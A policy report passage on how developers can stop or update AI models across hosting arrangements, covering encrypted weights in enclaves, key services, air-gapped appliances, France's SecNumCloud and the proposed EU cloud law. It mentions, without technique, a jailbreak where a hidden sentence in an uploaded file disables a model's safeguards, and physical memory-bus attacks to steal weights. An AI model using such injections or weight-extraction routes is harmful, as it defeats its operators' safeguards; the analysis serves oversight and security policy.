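In their guide, Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to run the key service. If it runs on the developer's own machine, only the developer controls the key, but the enclave must reach the service over a network. If the developer uses a cloud company's standard key service, the cloud company can technically use the key too, and so can anyone who breaks into the developer's cloud account. Running the service inside the enclave protects best against theft because the key never leaves, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND, an American research institute, in effect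 requires this for the most dangerous models. But a key kept there is harder to withdraw, which may make a recall more difficult. The developer would need to build another way to stop the model into the program.

For risky models, the guide suggests keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights, so the developer has to act each time a copy starts. An air-gapped customer wants to start copies without the developer. Fortanix, a security company, advertises attestation and key management for disconnected defence systems. If the key service is behind the air gap with the model, the developer can't withdraw anything without the customer's help.

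Less obviously, a developer may also depend on the companies that vouch for the hardware. Cohere's encrypted service relies on Intel's attestation service, and the key service in NVIDIA's design rejects hardware whose certificates have been revoked. Even if a European developer held all its own keys, an American chip company could prevent its copies from restarting by revoking a certificate or closing a verification service. None of these documents describes that happening. A developer could reduce the risk by running its own verification service and storing the certificates it needs, but verification would still ultimately depend on the chip company's signature.

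#### How well the seal holds

The hardware has improved quickly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 encrypted data on its way from the processor but left the graphics chip's memory and the direct links between chips unprotected. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the next generation protects the weights in all three places. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from this kind of protection at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

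In October 2026, NVIDIA extended confidential computing to dedicated physical servers, including servers that customers own, so that leading developers could run protected models on them, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (界面新闻, 2026).

The main weakness is physical access. In an attack called TEE.fail, made public in October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recovered data that the hardware was supposed to keep secret. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix, because its technology was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position. The survey explains that chip companies accepted this weakness in exchange for speed, and that they sell the technology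 together with cloud operators, whose guards and locked doors make up for much of it. That protection is missing when a customer such as a ministry keeps the server in its own basement, because the customer controls access to the room and is the party the developer wants to keep out.

The chip's memory may need further protection. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that standard software stores weights in long, unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order, which would help an attacker with access to the raw memory reassemble the model. Its method scatters the blocks to make this harder. An enclave protects only the copy inside it, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a careless backup of the weights could defeat the protection entirely.

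These attacks take skill and breach the customer's contract, so a bank is unlikely to try them. A government with its own cyber agency might, if a foreign order had cut off a vital system. Encrypting the weights is therefore a fairly reliable way to remotely stop most companies from using a model, but it is less reliable against a determined state.

Encryption cannot prevent a copy from being shut down. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, observes that anyone who controls the host machine can deny service "at will". The ministry can always switch off its own server, as can a cloud operator that hosts the server for the ministry.

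### Fixing a model instead of stopping it

Stopping a model can take just one message, but repairing it requires the developer to make something new and get it installed. How hard that is depends on what needs repair.

New weights replace the model itself. They come as a large file and can change any of the model's behaviour, so a careful customer will retest its applications before switching. The supplier of a hosted service can make the change overnight. When the model runs on the customer's premises, the developer delivers the file and the customer decides whether and when to load it.

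New safeguards outside the weights are quicker to make. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 this way, with a better classifier. When a model runs on-premises, the classifier has to run beside it on the customer's machine, where the customer could switch the classifier off. The developer can prevent this by putting the classifier inside the enclave and releasing the key only to a program that includes the classifier.

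Serving software is the program that loads the model and handles requests. A customer with readable weights can often patch it without the developer, since much serving software is open source. If the weights are encrypted, the customer can't do this alone, because any patch changes the program's attestation record, and the key service withholds the decryption key until the developer approves the new version. If a government order then forbids the developer to help, the customer can't fix known security flaws in the program.

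The same check lets a developer force an update. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise removing a flawed enclave's access to the key as soon as the enclave is retired, since an attacker could otherwise start the old version and use its flaw to steal the weights. After that, a customer has to install the repaired program to restart the model.

An air-gapped system is disconnected from outside networks, so someone usually has to bring updates in physically. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* tells customers to download the software on a connected machine, move it on a portable drive and verify that the file is intact. According to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), the company that supplies a sealed server running Google's Gemini model offers two ways to update it. The server can connect briefly to Google over a private connection,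 or the company can replace it with a new server that has the new version.

An order to stop serving a customer normally stops updates too, but a government can exempt them. Chavez recalls that when the US government banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, it let American users keep receiving updates for a time. A similar exemption for AI models would keep a foreign customer's copy safer during a dispute.

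### What the developer can see

A developer may be able to stop a model but never learn that it should. On its own service, it can scan requests for signs of misuse, notice that one user is probing the safeguards, and suspend that account. Confidential computing is meant to keep the developer from seeing those requests. In NVIDIA's blueprint for putting proprietary models in customers' data centres, the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights but does not see inputs or outputs, and the customer decides what usage data anyone may log. European buyers who worry about American data-access orders are asking for this kind of confidentiality.

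A developer that can't see how a copy is used can still find flaws more easily than misuse. A weakness in the weights is the same in every copy, so the developer can discover it in its own tests or on its hosted service and then warn everyone. The jailbreak behind the June order, for example, was found by researchers at Amazon, not through a customer's logs. But if a ministry employee uses a sealed copy to write attack code, only the ministry can detect it.

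The developer can still get some information without exposing anyone's documents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the decryption key, which would let the developer see when and where a copy starts, though not what it does. A customer could also run the monitoring itself and agree to report figures such as the number of requests its filters blocked each week, but the developer would have to trust those reports.

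### Six arrangements compared

The table gives the usual position for each arrangement. Contracts vary, most of all where a European partner runs the cloud.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights and keys | Who can stop it | How fast | How fixes arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer, often on rented machines | Developer; also the company that owns the machines | Minutes to hours | Developer installs them for everyone |
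| US cloud company's service | Cloud company hosts the weights; either company may hold the keys | Cloud company; developer through its keys or contract | Minutes to hours, or longer if the two must coordinate | Developer supplies them and the cloud service deploys them |
| Cloud run by a European partner | Partner hosts the weights; keys with the partner, the US supplier or the developer | Partner; a US company only if it kept a key, licence or open channel | Partner at once; US company at the next check or expiry | US company sends them; partner tests and installs them |
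| Air-gapped vendor appliance | Customer's site holds encrypted weights; key service may be inside the air gap | Customer; vendor only through a built-in expiry | Customer at once; vendor in weeks or months, if at all | Portable drive, brief private link or replacement server |
| Licensed weights on-premises | Customer holds the weights, readable or encrypted | Customer; developer only through a key or licence that the customer can't bypass | Customer at once; developer at the next check, restart or expiry | Developer delivers them; customer installs them |
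| Openly published weights | Anyone who downloads them | Each operator, for its own copy | Developer never | Developer publishes a new version; each operator chooses |

When a developer hosts its model on rented machines, the owner of those machines can also stop it. *CloakLM* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral among the companies that give up physical control of the hardware their models run on. An American company can therefore shut down a European developer's hosted service if the developer rents its servers.

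A developer's power over a model drops most sharply once somebody else can read the weights, and the developer can't regain it. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how governments could restrain a catastrophically dangerous model, concludes that after a public release it could become effectively impossible to stop people running it. If the developer shared the weights with only a few organisations, the authorities might prevent further spread but would find it extremely difficult to confirm that nobody had made another copy. If a licensed customer promised to delete its files, the developer would have the same problem confirming that no copies remained.

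Legal duties to stop a model have tended to end where the developer's control ends. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a bill's definition of "full shutdown" that included modified versions of a model only if the developer controlled them. It also examines four companies' safety frameworks and finds that none required the developer to build a means of interrupting a model already in use. One framework does provide for stopping a model, by deciding not to release it.

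### A hypothetical ministry

Suppose that a European interior ministry uses an American developer's model to summarise documents. On Monday the developer discovers that a sentence hidden in an uploaded file can switch off the model's safeguards. It wants to stop the ministry's copy that day and expects to have a fix in a week.

If the ministry uses the developer's own service, the developer retires the version by midday and moves ministry staff to an older model. The new classifier is in place the following Monday. If the ministry uses the model through a US cloud company, the developer may need that company's help to withdraw the version, and the new classifier may arrive later.

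If a European partner controls the model, the developer has to explain the flaw and ask the partner to stop or update the model. The partner can stop it within an hour, but may want to see evidence first, and will test any fix before installing it, so an update that would have taken one week could easily take two. If the partner's copy needed a new key from the developer each night, the developer could stop the model within a day by withholding the key, without the partner's agreement.

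The developer can't send messages to the air-gapped appliance, so it has to phone the ministry. The ministry can shut the appliance down at once, but must then wait for someone to bring the fix through security on a drive or a new server, which may well take longer than making the fix. A developer that licenses weights to run on the ministry's own machines is in much the same position, unless the weights are encrypted and the program must repeatedly get the developer's permission to run.

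If the developer has published the weights openly, it may not know that the ministry has a copy. It can post a warning and hope that someone at the ministry reads it. But the ministry's engineers don't have to wait a week, because they can write a filter that evening or train the weakness out of the model themselves.

The ministry can stop the model on Monday in every arrangement, if only by no longer using it. The arrangements differ in whether the developer can stop it over the ministry's objection. The ministry might object for a decent reason, such as being able to refuse outside files for a week and keep running the system on its own files. It knows its work better than the developer does, but it also has an interest in playing down the danger.

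### The same switch for safety and politics

Now suppose that the US government sanctions the ministry, and the developer must stop serving it. The developer can again take any step that it could take alone in the safety case. It can retire the ministry's access, refuse the next key request or let the licence run out. The key service checks a machine's evidence against a list, and it works the same way whether an engineer or a sanctions lawyer edited the list. A contract clause reserving the switch for emergencies would not stop the developer, because a sanctions order overrides contracts.

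Engineers can make the political use harder, but each method has a cost in safety.

A longer licence gives the ministry more time to find another supplier, but it also lets a dangerous copy keep running for that extra time. A European trustee could hold the keys. An American order would not bind it directly, although ProcoliX's retreat from the court in The Hague shows that a European company may give way anyway. The developer would also have to persuade the trustee before it could stop an unsafe model. Requiring both the developer and a European authority to approve any stop has the same drawback, and if they disagreed during an emergency, the model could not be stopped.

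A safety flaw affects a model version wherever it runs, while a sanction targets a particular customer. A developer might be able to use this difference by building a key service that can withdraw a version from everyone but can't single out one buyer. Washington would then have to cut off American companies to cut off one ministry, which would make a targeted sanction much more damaging to the United States. This design would not have helped in June 2026, when the order targeted the models themselves.

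## What does France's SecNumCloud certificate protect against?

SecNumCloud is a certificate that ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, awards to cloud services that meet its rules. The early versions covered ordinary security, such as encryption, access to server rooms and staff training. In March 2022 ANSSI added rules meant to stop foreign governments from reaching French customers through their cloud providers, and its director now wants the EU to adopt the same approach.

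That director, Vincent Strubel, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath on 30 April 2026 that SecNumCloud offers the strongest guarantee available against foreign laws of this kind. He also told the inquiry what the certificate cannot do (minutes of the hearing, Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026).

### How a service qualifies

A provider seeks the certificate for a particular service, not for the whole company. The rulebook, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), covers four kinds of service:

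- infrastructure, meaning rented computing power and storage;
- tools for running containers, which are applications packaged with the software they need;
- platforms on which customers run their own applications;
- finished software, such as email.

The provider must meet every requirement for the kinds of service it chooses to certify. It may also sell uncertified services, but it can't claim the certificate for those.

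Patience (2026), in *S3NS & Sovereignty*, counts 276 SecNumCloud requirements in 15 areas, and Strubel speaks of 1,200 points to check. According to LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*, an assessment centre audits the service, records any deviations and sends its findings to ANSSI, which decides whether to certify it. If a service later loses its certificate, customers can end their contracts without penalty. The provider must also tell them within one month about any change, such as a new foreign shareholder, that could affect its compliance with the rules on non-European law.

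### Who has to use it

The obligation grew in stages. In July 2021 the French government adopted its "cloud at the centre" doctrine. According to Szczepanski (2026) in *Trusted Cloud*, the doctrine required the state to use the cloud by default for all new digital projects. It also recommended protecting sensitive data from non-European law, and SecNumCloud became the way to show that a service provided this protection.

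Parliament turned part of this into law in May 2024. Article 31 of the SREN law (Journal officiel, *LOI n° 2024-449 du 21 mai 2024*, 2024) requires the state and its agencies, when they entrust particularly sensitive data to a private cloud company, to see to it that the service protects the data against unauthorised access by the authorities of non-EU countries. Socialist deputies later proposed an amendment in the Assemblée nationale that would require the state and its agencies to "guarantee" this protection, because they considered the original verb too weak.

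For almost two years the law had no implementing decree. Opponents of a data-processing project complained to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, that the data protection authority, the CNIL, had therefore treated Article 31 as not yet in force. The prime minister signed decree 2026-272 on 14 April 2026, and it took effect three days later. The decree requires a French qualification or an equivalent European certificate, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services* (2026). It also names six public interest groups that the requirement covers, including the digital health agency and the national register of applications for social housing.

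The decree lets a body whose project was already under way with a non-compliant provider ask for a temporary exemption. Until a compliant service is available in France, the exemption can last one year at a time. Once one is available, it can last up to 18 months. An earlier version, the French government's *Draft Decree on the protection of strategic and sensitive data*, required the responsible minister to give reasons for each exemption, the prime minister to approve it, and the decision to be public. The draft also excluded many defence and intelligence systems.

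Article 31 does not cover town halls or regions. Latombe reports in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* that the Senate has adopted a bill that would extend the duty to some of them. Most private companies can choose for themselves, except operators of vital importance, the French term for organisations whose failure would endanger the country. Strubel said that these operators must use a SecNumCloud service for any critical system they put in the cloud.

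### What section 19.6 requires

The rules on foreign law are mainly in section 19.6 of the 2022 text. They apply to the provider, its owners and its suppliers:

- The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU country.
- No single company from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of its capital or voting rights, and all such companies together may not hold more than 39%. They may not have a veto or appoint most of the board.
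- A supplier that is based outside the EU, or controlled from there, must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. This includes technical records about customers, such as logs, access settings and administrators' identities.
- Such a supplier must also guarantee that the provider can keep operating the service on its own, unless the supplier itself holds the certificate.

SecNumCloud requires the provider to store and process data in the EU and to run the service from there. Staff outside the EU may help customers with problems, but only under access controls and supervision from inside the EU.

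The third rule responds directly to the CLOUD Act. If an American supplier has no technical means of obtaining the data, ordering it to hand the data over should produce nothing. The ownership caps make it harder for a foreign parent company to order the provider to fetch the data instead.

The duty to keep operating is meant to prevent a cutoff, but it is loosely defined. The provider must be able to maintain the service with its own skills, or with services available from at least two outside companies. The definition doesn't require those companies to be European, so as worded it would let a provider rely on two American ones, and a single US order could stop both. The definition also sets no minimum period and doesn't mention updates. A supplier's guarantee protects most when the provider already has the staff, software and keys it needs. A US order would override a guarantee that only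 promises future help.

ANSSI warns that Section 19.6 offers no strong technical guarantee against the provider's own access to customers' data, only contractual commitments. It advises customers who want more protection to encrypt their data with keys they control. Strubel doubts that encryption is enough, because the cloud needs the key to process the data, and he thinks confidential computing is not yet reliable enough or widely usable. Customers therefore have to trust the operator, which is why ANSSI insists on a European one.

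### Google's software with a French operator

The best test of these rules is S3NS, a company that the French defence and technology group Thales set up with Google in 2022. It sells a version of Google's cloud called PREMI3NS. On 17 December 2025, ANSSI certified PREMI3NS's infrastructure, platform and container services for three years (*Décision de qualification d'un service*, 2025). Thales is the majority shareholder, and the ownership cap limits Google to 24%.

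Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* says that S3NS employs nearly 200 people in France. S3NS says in a press release carried by Medianet that only its own employees run the service, in French data centres. Google's engineers write the software but have no role in its daily operation.

Google sends S3NS new code every day, because a large cloud contains many programs that need frequent repairs. S3NS quarantines, analyses and approves each update before installing it. Strubel confirmed that S3NS's teams have access to the source code and can inspect and test every update. He added that they, like anyone reading code, cannot find every flaw or hidden function. But he said S3NS checks Google's updates far more carefully than French ministries check the Microsoft updates that install almost automatically on their computers.

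This arrangement removes the simplest kind of remote stop, in which a supplier sends a harmful update or closes an account. Google would have to hide a stop instruction well enough to get past S3NS's checks, which would be risky for a large company even under government pressure.

One French deputy objected in a written question to the Assemblée nationale that S3NS and Bleu, a similar venture using Microsoft's technology, only look French and still depend on American technology. Strubel finds the label "hybrid" misleading because every certified service uses some non-European technology, such as operating systems, databases or the software that divides one machine among several customers. He thinks the important question is who operates the service.

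### What happens if the updates stop

If the US government forbade Google to supply S3NS, ministries could still log in the next morning, because Google cannot switch the service off. For this reason, Strubel says the kill-switch scenario does not apply to certified clouds. But he also said a long interruption of updates would be a major problem for any cloud, because security deteriorates quickly without them. If Europe as a whole lost access to American updates, the situation would soon become untenable, and he knows of nobody who has a solution.

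Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy writing the inquiry's report, asked him how long a service could run without updates. He gave no figure, but he had said earlier that software companies and researchers worldwide disclose about 50,000 flaws a year, and that attackers exploit a third of them on the day of disclosure. A cloud without updates might therefore be exposed to serious attacks within days or weeks, even though it still worked.

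S3NS could shut down the most exposed functions and try to write fixes itself, helped by its access to Google's code. But inspecting code is much easier than maintaining it. When Chatelain asked whether the aim was to be able to rebuild the software from the source code, Strubel replied only that the French teams can inspect, test and verify it. With about 200 employees, S3NS could hardly replace Google's engineers for long.

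S3NS might also lose its certificate if updates stopped. ANSSI requires providers to use stable software that receives security patches, so S3NS would have to produce the patches itself or find another source. If it couldn't, ANSSI would have to either withdraw the certificate from a service that ministries relied on or leave it in place even though the service no longer met the rules.

Scaleway, a French competitor of S3NS, makes a similar argument about security in *SecNumCloud* and adds that customers would get no new functions. It also notes that SecNumCloud does not require open technology. Customers have a right to recover their data in a documented format, but they might have to rebuild applications that depend on Google's services. Scaleway has an interest in making S3NS look fragile, but its warning about updates agrees with Strubel's.

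### Does the certificate cover AI models?

ANSSI's decision on S3NS covers the cloud and names no AI model. If a ministry installs a model on the certified service, the certificate covers the machines, storage and administration beneath the model, but not the model itself. In March 2026 Patience listed the foundations of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI, among the services S3NS planned to add over the following 18 months.

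Marketing can blur this difference. A white paper by the consultancy Wavestone (2026), written with S3NS and Google, calls AI on PREMI3NS "trusted AI", a phrase in which all three companies have a commercial interest. The certificate supports the phrase for hosting, but it is not evidence that the model is accurate or that its safeguards work.

A provider could ask ANSSI to certify a chatbot as finished software. The initial review would include an attempt to break in through the user interface and an audit of security functions such as login and the separation of customers' data. Neither test would show whether the chatbot could help a user write attack code, or whether a sentence hidden in a document could switch off its safeguards.

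Strubel doubts that anyone can certify AI properly yet. He said no existing method gives AI systems security guarantees comparable to those for ordinary software, and that it is often impossible to tell whether a strange result came from an attack or a fault in the model. He also said a model cannot be repaired with a simple patch, because changing it means retraining it. This is true of the weights, but a developer can sometimes fix the surrounding safeguards instead, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. ANSSI is working on evaluation methods with French computer scientists through INESIA, a national institute for AI security.

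Whether Section 19.6 affects a developer's control depends on who supplies the model. If a ministry brings its own model to S3NS, the section doesn't affect that control, because its rules on foreign suppliers apply only to companies that the cloud provider uses to deliver its service. An American developer could still stop a licensed model there by withholding a key that the model must regularly fetch.

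The rules would matter most if S3NS offered a Google model as part of a certified service. Google would then be a supplier under section 19.6, so it could not have any technical means of reading what users typed. S3NS would also have to be able to keep the service running without Google. Google could no longer watch for misuse, and it would probably need S3NS's agreement to withdraw an unsafe version.

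### Security rule or protectionism?

American companies complain that SecNumCloud excludes them because of their nationality. A service that Amazon wholly owns would fail the 24% ownership limit however secure it was. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has called the rules a barrier to digital trade. BSA, a trade association for software companies, warned in its 2021 comments on the draft that discriminating against any country, inside or outside the EU, would probably be incompatible with European and international law.

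The French government replies that it judges every applicant by the same criteria. In a written answer to the Assemblée nationale, it said that any Amazon service would have to meet version 3.2, including its rules on non-European law. Strubel made a better argument when he told deputies that the rules deal with the powers a foreign state could use against France, whatever its present intentions, because technology choices can last 20 or 30 years and alliances may change. He also denied that ANSSI bends its judgements to help French companies, and compared it to the officials who check the safety of both Airbus and Boeing aircraft while other officials promote Airbus. In a second hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 67* (2026), he rejected both the systematic exclusion of suppliers and the "illusion" of digital self-sufficiency.

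The rules discriminate by ownership, but the danger they address also depends on ownership. A US court can compel Amazon because Amazon is American, and a technical audit cannot change that. S3NS shows that American technology can enter the French market if its owner gives up control of the service. This requirement demands a lot of Google, which must share the business with Thales, and it may well help French industry, but that would not make the security reason false. The critics have a stronger point about the exact limits, since section 19.6 doesn't explain why a 24% shareholder is acceptable and a 25% one is not.

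The same dispute held up the EU's cloud certificate, EUCS. ENISA began drafting it in 2020, and France wanted the highest level to include rules like those in section 19.6. The Netherlands and several other governments objected, partly because they feared losing access to American services. A March 2024 draft replaced the ownership rules mainly with requests for more information from providers. That July, the CNIL protested that providers could no longer use the certificate to prove that they protected data from foreign governments, as they can with SecNumCloud. It wanted such protection for the most sensitive personal data, including health records. The scheme then stalled. Strubel hopes that a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act will reopen the question. The proposed EU cloud law has its own levels of protection.

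Germany has been less willing to copy the French approach. Its cybersecurity agency, the BSI, prefers graded criteria with several levels of control. Strubel thinks scores are useful for measuring dependence but dangerous as a test of exposure to foreign law, because a provider could earn a good overall score and still be fully subject to American orders. ANSSI (2025) nevertheless committed to developing common European standards in a joint statement with the BSI. France does not accept Germany's existing cloud certificate, C5, as equivalent to SecNumCloud.

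### How far does "immunity" go?

In its announcement, reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *S3NS Received SecNumCloud Qualification for PREMI3NS Trusted Cloud*, S3NS promises "immunity from non-European extraterritorial laws". ANSSI's decision certifies only that the service offers "protection". The difference matters for European companies that do business abroad, as OVHcloud has found in Canada.

On 19 April 2024, Canadian investigators obtained an order requiring OVHcloud's French parent and its Canadian subsidiary to hand over subscriber and account data linked to servers outside Canada. OVHcloud objected that French law forbids it to hand over such data outside official treaties. Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty* gives the penalties for breaking that law as up to €90,000 and six months in prison. In September 2025, an Ontario judge upheld the order, ruling that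 national security outweighed the other concerns, and gave the company until 27 October to comply.

A Canadian lawyer writes on privacylawyer.ca (2025) that the judge found the French parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada and faced little risk under French law. The lawyer considers the decision deeply flawed and warns that it could undermine Canada's attempts to protect its data from foreign courts. The French government was alarmed too, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*.

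OVHcloud did not hand over the data to the Canadian authorities' satisfaction, and the authorities have since brought criminal charges. *Le Canada menace d'attaquer en justice le Français OVHcloud* (Boero, 2026) reported on 3 August 2026 that both the parent and the subsidiary were accused of disobeying the order. They also face a charge of obstructing justice. OVHcloud says it acted in good faith and will contest both charges. It argues that its national subsidiaries are separate companies, each subject to the law of the country where it stores data. CyberInsider reports OVHcloud's claim that Canada should have used a legal assistance treaty, and that French authorities had said they could handle such a request within weeks.

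The Canadian order did not directly test SecNumCloud, because some of the servers were in Britain and Australia, where a certified service could not store data. But section 19.6 would not have ruled out the same conflict over a certified service in France. The section limits foreign ownership of the provider, not the provider's own business abroad. It also keeps data away from foreign suppliers, whereas the order went to the provider itself, which has its customers' account details because it needs them to run the service.

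European ownership still helped OVHcloud. It could refuse with French law on its side, and Canada could not simply send police to a French data centre. An American provider that receives an American order has no foreign parent to protect it and can be punished at home. But a European provider with a large business in the country that issues the order may have too much to lose by refusing. S3NS runs its cloud from France, but its parent, Thales, also does business in the United States, so American authorities might try to pressure Thales. The rules in section 19.6 do not cover pressure of this kind.

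ITIF's *SecNumCloud 3.2.a*, an English translation of the 2021 draft, shows that ANSSI already expected some risk from foreign laws to remain, because the draft required providers to list it. Under the final text, customers have a right to receive, on request, the information they need to assess the risk that their data falls under non-EU law. A ministry could use that right to ask where the provider and its parent have subsidiaries, staff and important customers, and what they would do if a foreign court threatened them.

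## What would the proposed EU cloud law do to remote stops and updates?

The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, would rate the cloud services that public bodies buy against one set of EU rules. It is part of the package Virkkunen presented when she promised that nobody would have a kill switch over Europe's critical systems. For the more sensitive public services, cloud providers would have to block any feature that lets a foreign software supplier disrupt a system remotely, but they could still install foreign updates they had checked themselves. The law could not make an American company keep sending those updates, and the draft leaves unclear how far its rules apply to AI models.

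The Commission had already included a sovereignty score among the criteria for ranking bidders in a €180 million tender for cloud services for EU institutions, under a framework published in October 2025. The Act uses pass-or-fail conditions instead. To reach a given level, a service must meet every condition for that level and all lower ones. This answers Strubel's objection that a good overall score can hide full exposure to American orders.

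### The four levels

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the conditions for four "Union assurance levels". The Commission estimates that about 70% of public contracts would need only level 1, about 20% level 2, under 10% level 3 and about 1% level 4. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* places defence in level 4.

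| Level | May a non-EU company control the provider? | Main protection against a remote stop | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | None | The provider itself |
| 2 | Yes, if the provider shows that foreign owners and governments can't disrupt the service | Provider blocks disruptive remote features and plans for the loss of a supplier | Independent auditor |
| 3 | No, unless the Commission has approved the controlling country | As level 2, with EU citizens as staff | Independent auditor |
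| 4 | No | As level 3, and no foreign control over how the software develops | Independent auditor |

Providers at every level must be established in the EU and generally keep customers' data there. An American company's Irish subsidiary could meet both conditions at level 1, which does not require the service to keep running if the US government orders it stopped. Most public contracts would therefore gain no protection against a cutoff.

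One Level 1 rule might unexpectedly affect American AI developers. A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that no law or practice in its home country requires it to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities there before anyone is known to have exploited them. In June 2026, Anthropic promised the US government that it would report significant jailbreaks, as part of the arrangement that ended the export controls. The draft does not settle whether a jailbreak counts as a software vulnerability, or whether such a promise counts as a practice that requires reporting. If both do, Anthropic might be unable to sell its own hosted service to European public bodies even at the lowest level.

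### Who would have to use them

Each EU country would have a year after the law enters into force to identify the public activities that help preserve public order, and to choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. Under Article 29 of the European Commission's text, it would have to consider how sensitive the data is and how much harm unlawful foreign access or an interruption could do. Other public activities would need level 1. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) gives tourism campaigns and general administration as examples of level 1. It lists energy, healthcare and law enforcement as fields where activities that contribute to public order would need the higher levels.

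Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that the assessment would remain a national matter, with guidance from Brussels. After this first step, however, the Commission could impose a different level under Article 29(5) if it thought a government's choice inadequate. A public body that then had to change provider would have at most 12 months to move.

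Banks and other private companies in critical sectors could carry out the same assessment but would not have to. The Commission expects them to copy public buyers anyway, and it could later require assessments and protective measures in particular cases. Eurosmart (2026), an industry group, wants the assessments to be compulsory and organisations in highly critical sectors to use level 3 or 4 services.

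### What level 2 forbids

Level 2 contains two protections against a remote stop, and they apply to different companies.

One protection, in point 2.1(g) of Annex II, covers providers and subcontractors under third-country control. They must show that they have taken legal, technical and organisational measures to ensure that:

- the foreign owner does not use its control to restrict the provider's ability to deliver the service;
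- no foreign state or company can reach customers' data;
- no foreign state or company can interrupt the service or make it worse;
- the foreign owner does not oblige the provider to apply foreign sanctions, embargoes or similar measures, unless these are "legitimate" under EU or national law.

Much depends on whether "legitimate" means that the EU has adopted the same sanctions, as it has in many cases against Russia, or only that EU law doesn't forbid a company to comply. On the second reading, a provider could apply American sanctions against the International Criminal Court until the EU used its blocking statute.

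The other protection, in point 2.1(i), concerns software and applies regardless of who owns the provider. If a company established outside the EU supplies the software, the provider must block every remote feature able to "materially tamper with or disrupt" its systems, including during updates. The provider must also submit security-relevant foreign components to source code audits and have a documented plan for moving to other software if the supplier fails or a foreign government restricts it. Point 2.1(j) also applies the rule on remote features to open-source software.

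A French cloud company that runs American software would therefore be subject to the second set of duties but not the first. The second set may have a gap, however, because it covers software "provided, owned, and licensed by a legal entity established in a third country". If a Californian company owns a program and its Irish subsidiary licenses it to European customers, a third-country entity owns the software but doesn't license it. An auditor might disregard the subsidiary, but the wording doesn't clearly require that.

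### Updates, keys and licences

The rule would ban disruptive features but still allow foreign updates. The provider would have to close or control any channel through which a supplier can install new code without the provider's permission. If the provider downloads the code, tests it and installs it itself, the supplier cannot use an update to stop the system by surprise. S3NS already handles Google's code this way under SecNumCloud.

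Decryption keys would be a bigger problem for AI developers. If an enclave on a European cloud must request a key from an American developer each time it starts, the developer's power to refuse looks like a remote mechanism that can disrupt software. The provider would have to remove that mechanism or take control of it. Annex III also includes "cryptographic materials" that enable the service among the assets that must be located in the EU, so a key server in California would not comply. Moving the server to Frankfurt would meet the location requirement, but the ban on remote features would still be a problem if the developer operated the server from California.

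A nightly licence renewal would raise the same problem. A licence with a fixed end date is harder to classify, because the program stops without anyone sending it a signal. For level 3, but not level 2, Annex III requires evidence that foreign suppliers impose no unjustified licensing restrictions, and a very short licence might count as one.

The Act doesn't deal directly with a supplier that stops sending updates. The EU can set conditions for the cloud company, but it can't order Google to break an American export control. The Act relies instead on preparation by the cloud provider. Annex III calls for evidence that the provider has identified an alternative to the foreign software or, if there is no equivalent, a solution that keeps a minimum of functions working. The provider must test this replacement and have a plan for switching to it. These requirements are more concrete than SecNumCloud's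 duty to keep operating, but they don't specify how long the old system must remain secure.

Only level 4 directly addresses this dependence. The provider must show that no foreign state or company has effective control over the design, development, maintenance or evolution of its software. Effective control includes the ability to influence which security flaws get fixed and whether a component survives in the long term. S3NS could hardly meet this condition while Google writes the software. A provider could try to maintain its own version of an American open-source program, but it would need enough engineers to do so independently.

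The Act would also limit what a foreign developer learns from its model's use. From level 2, customer-generated data could not leave the EU or be used to train an AI system that a foreign company operates. Annex III calls for contracts that rule out using the data to improve the service or for any other secondary purpose. So an American developer could not collect a ministry's jailbreak attempts and use them to train a better classifier. Staff in Europe could probably still watch for misuse if the contract made this part of delivering the service.

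### What the auditor would ask for

The provider chooses and pays its auditor, which must be independent of it and review the service every year. Annex III lists the evidence that auditors should request, though the list is only indicative. For foreign software they should ask for:

- a complete inventory of components, with the origin of each;
- test reports showing that nobody can use a remote feature to disrupt the system;
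- procedures that apply the same check to every update, including firmware, the low-level code that runs a machine's hardware;
- a right for an independent auditor to inspect the source code.

Annex III goes further for providers controlled by a third country or a company there. Under point 7.2(d), the evidence should show that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with any request to interrupt or degrade the service. The provider should also record each such request, tell the customer about it and confirm that it refused.

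An American company could make its European subsidiary technically unable to obey Washington by giving it all the passwords and keys, letting local engineers approve every update, and keeping no access of its own. Making the subsidiary legally unable to obey is harder. EU law could forbid the subsidiary to comply, but the parent would remain subject to American law and might face penalties if it still had any means of complying.

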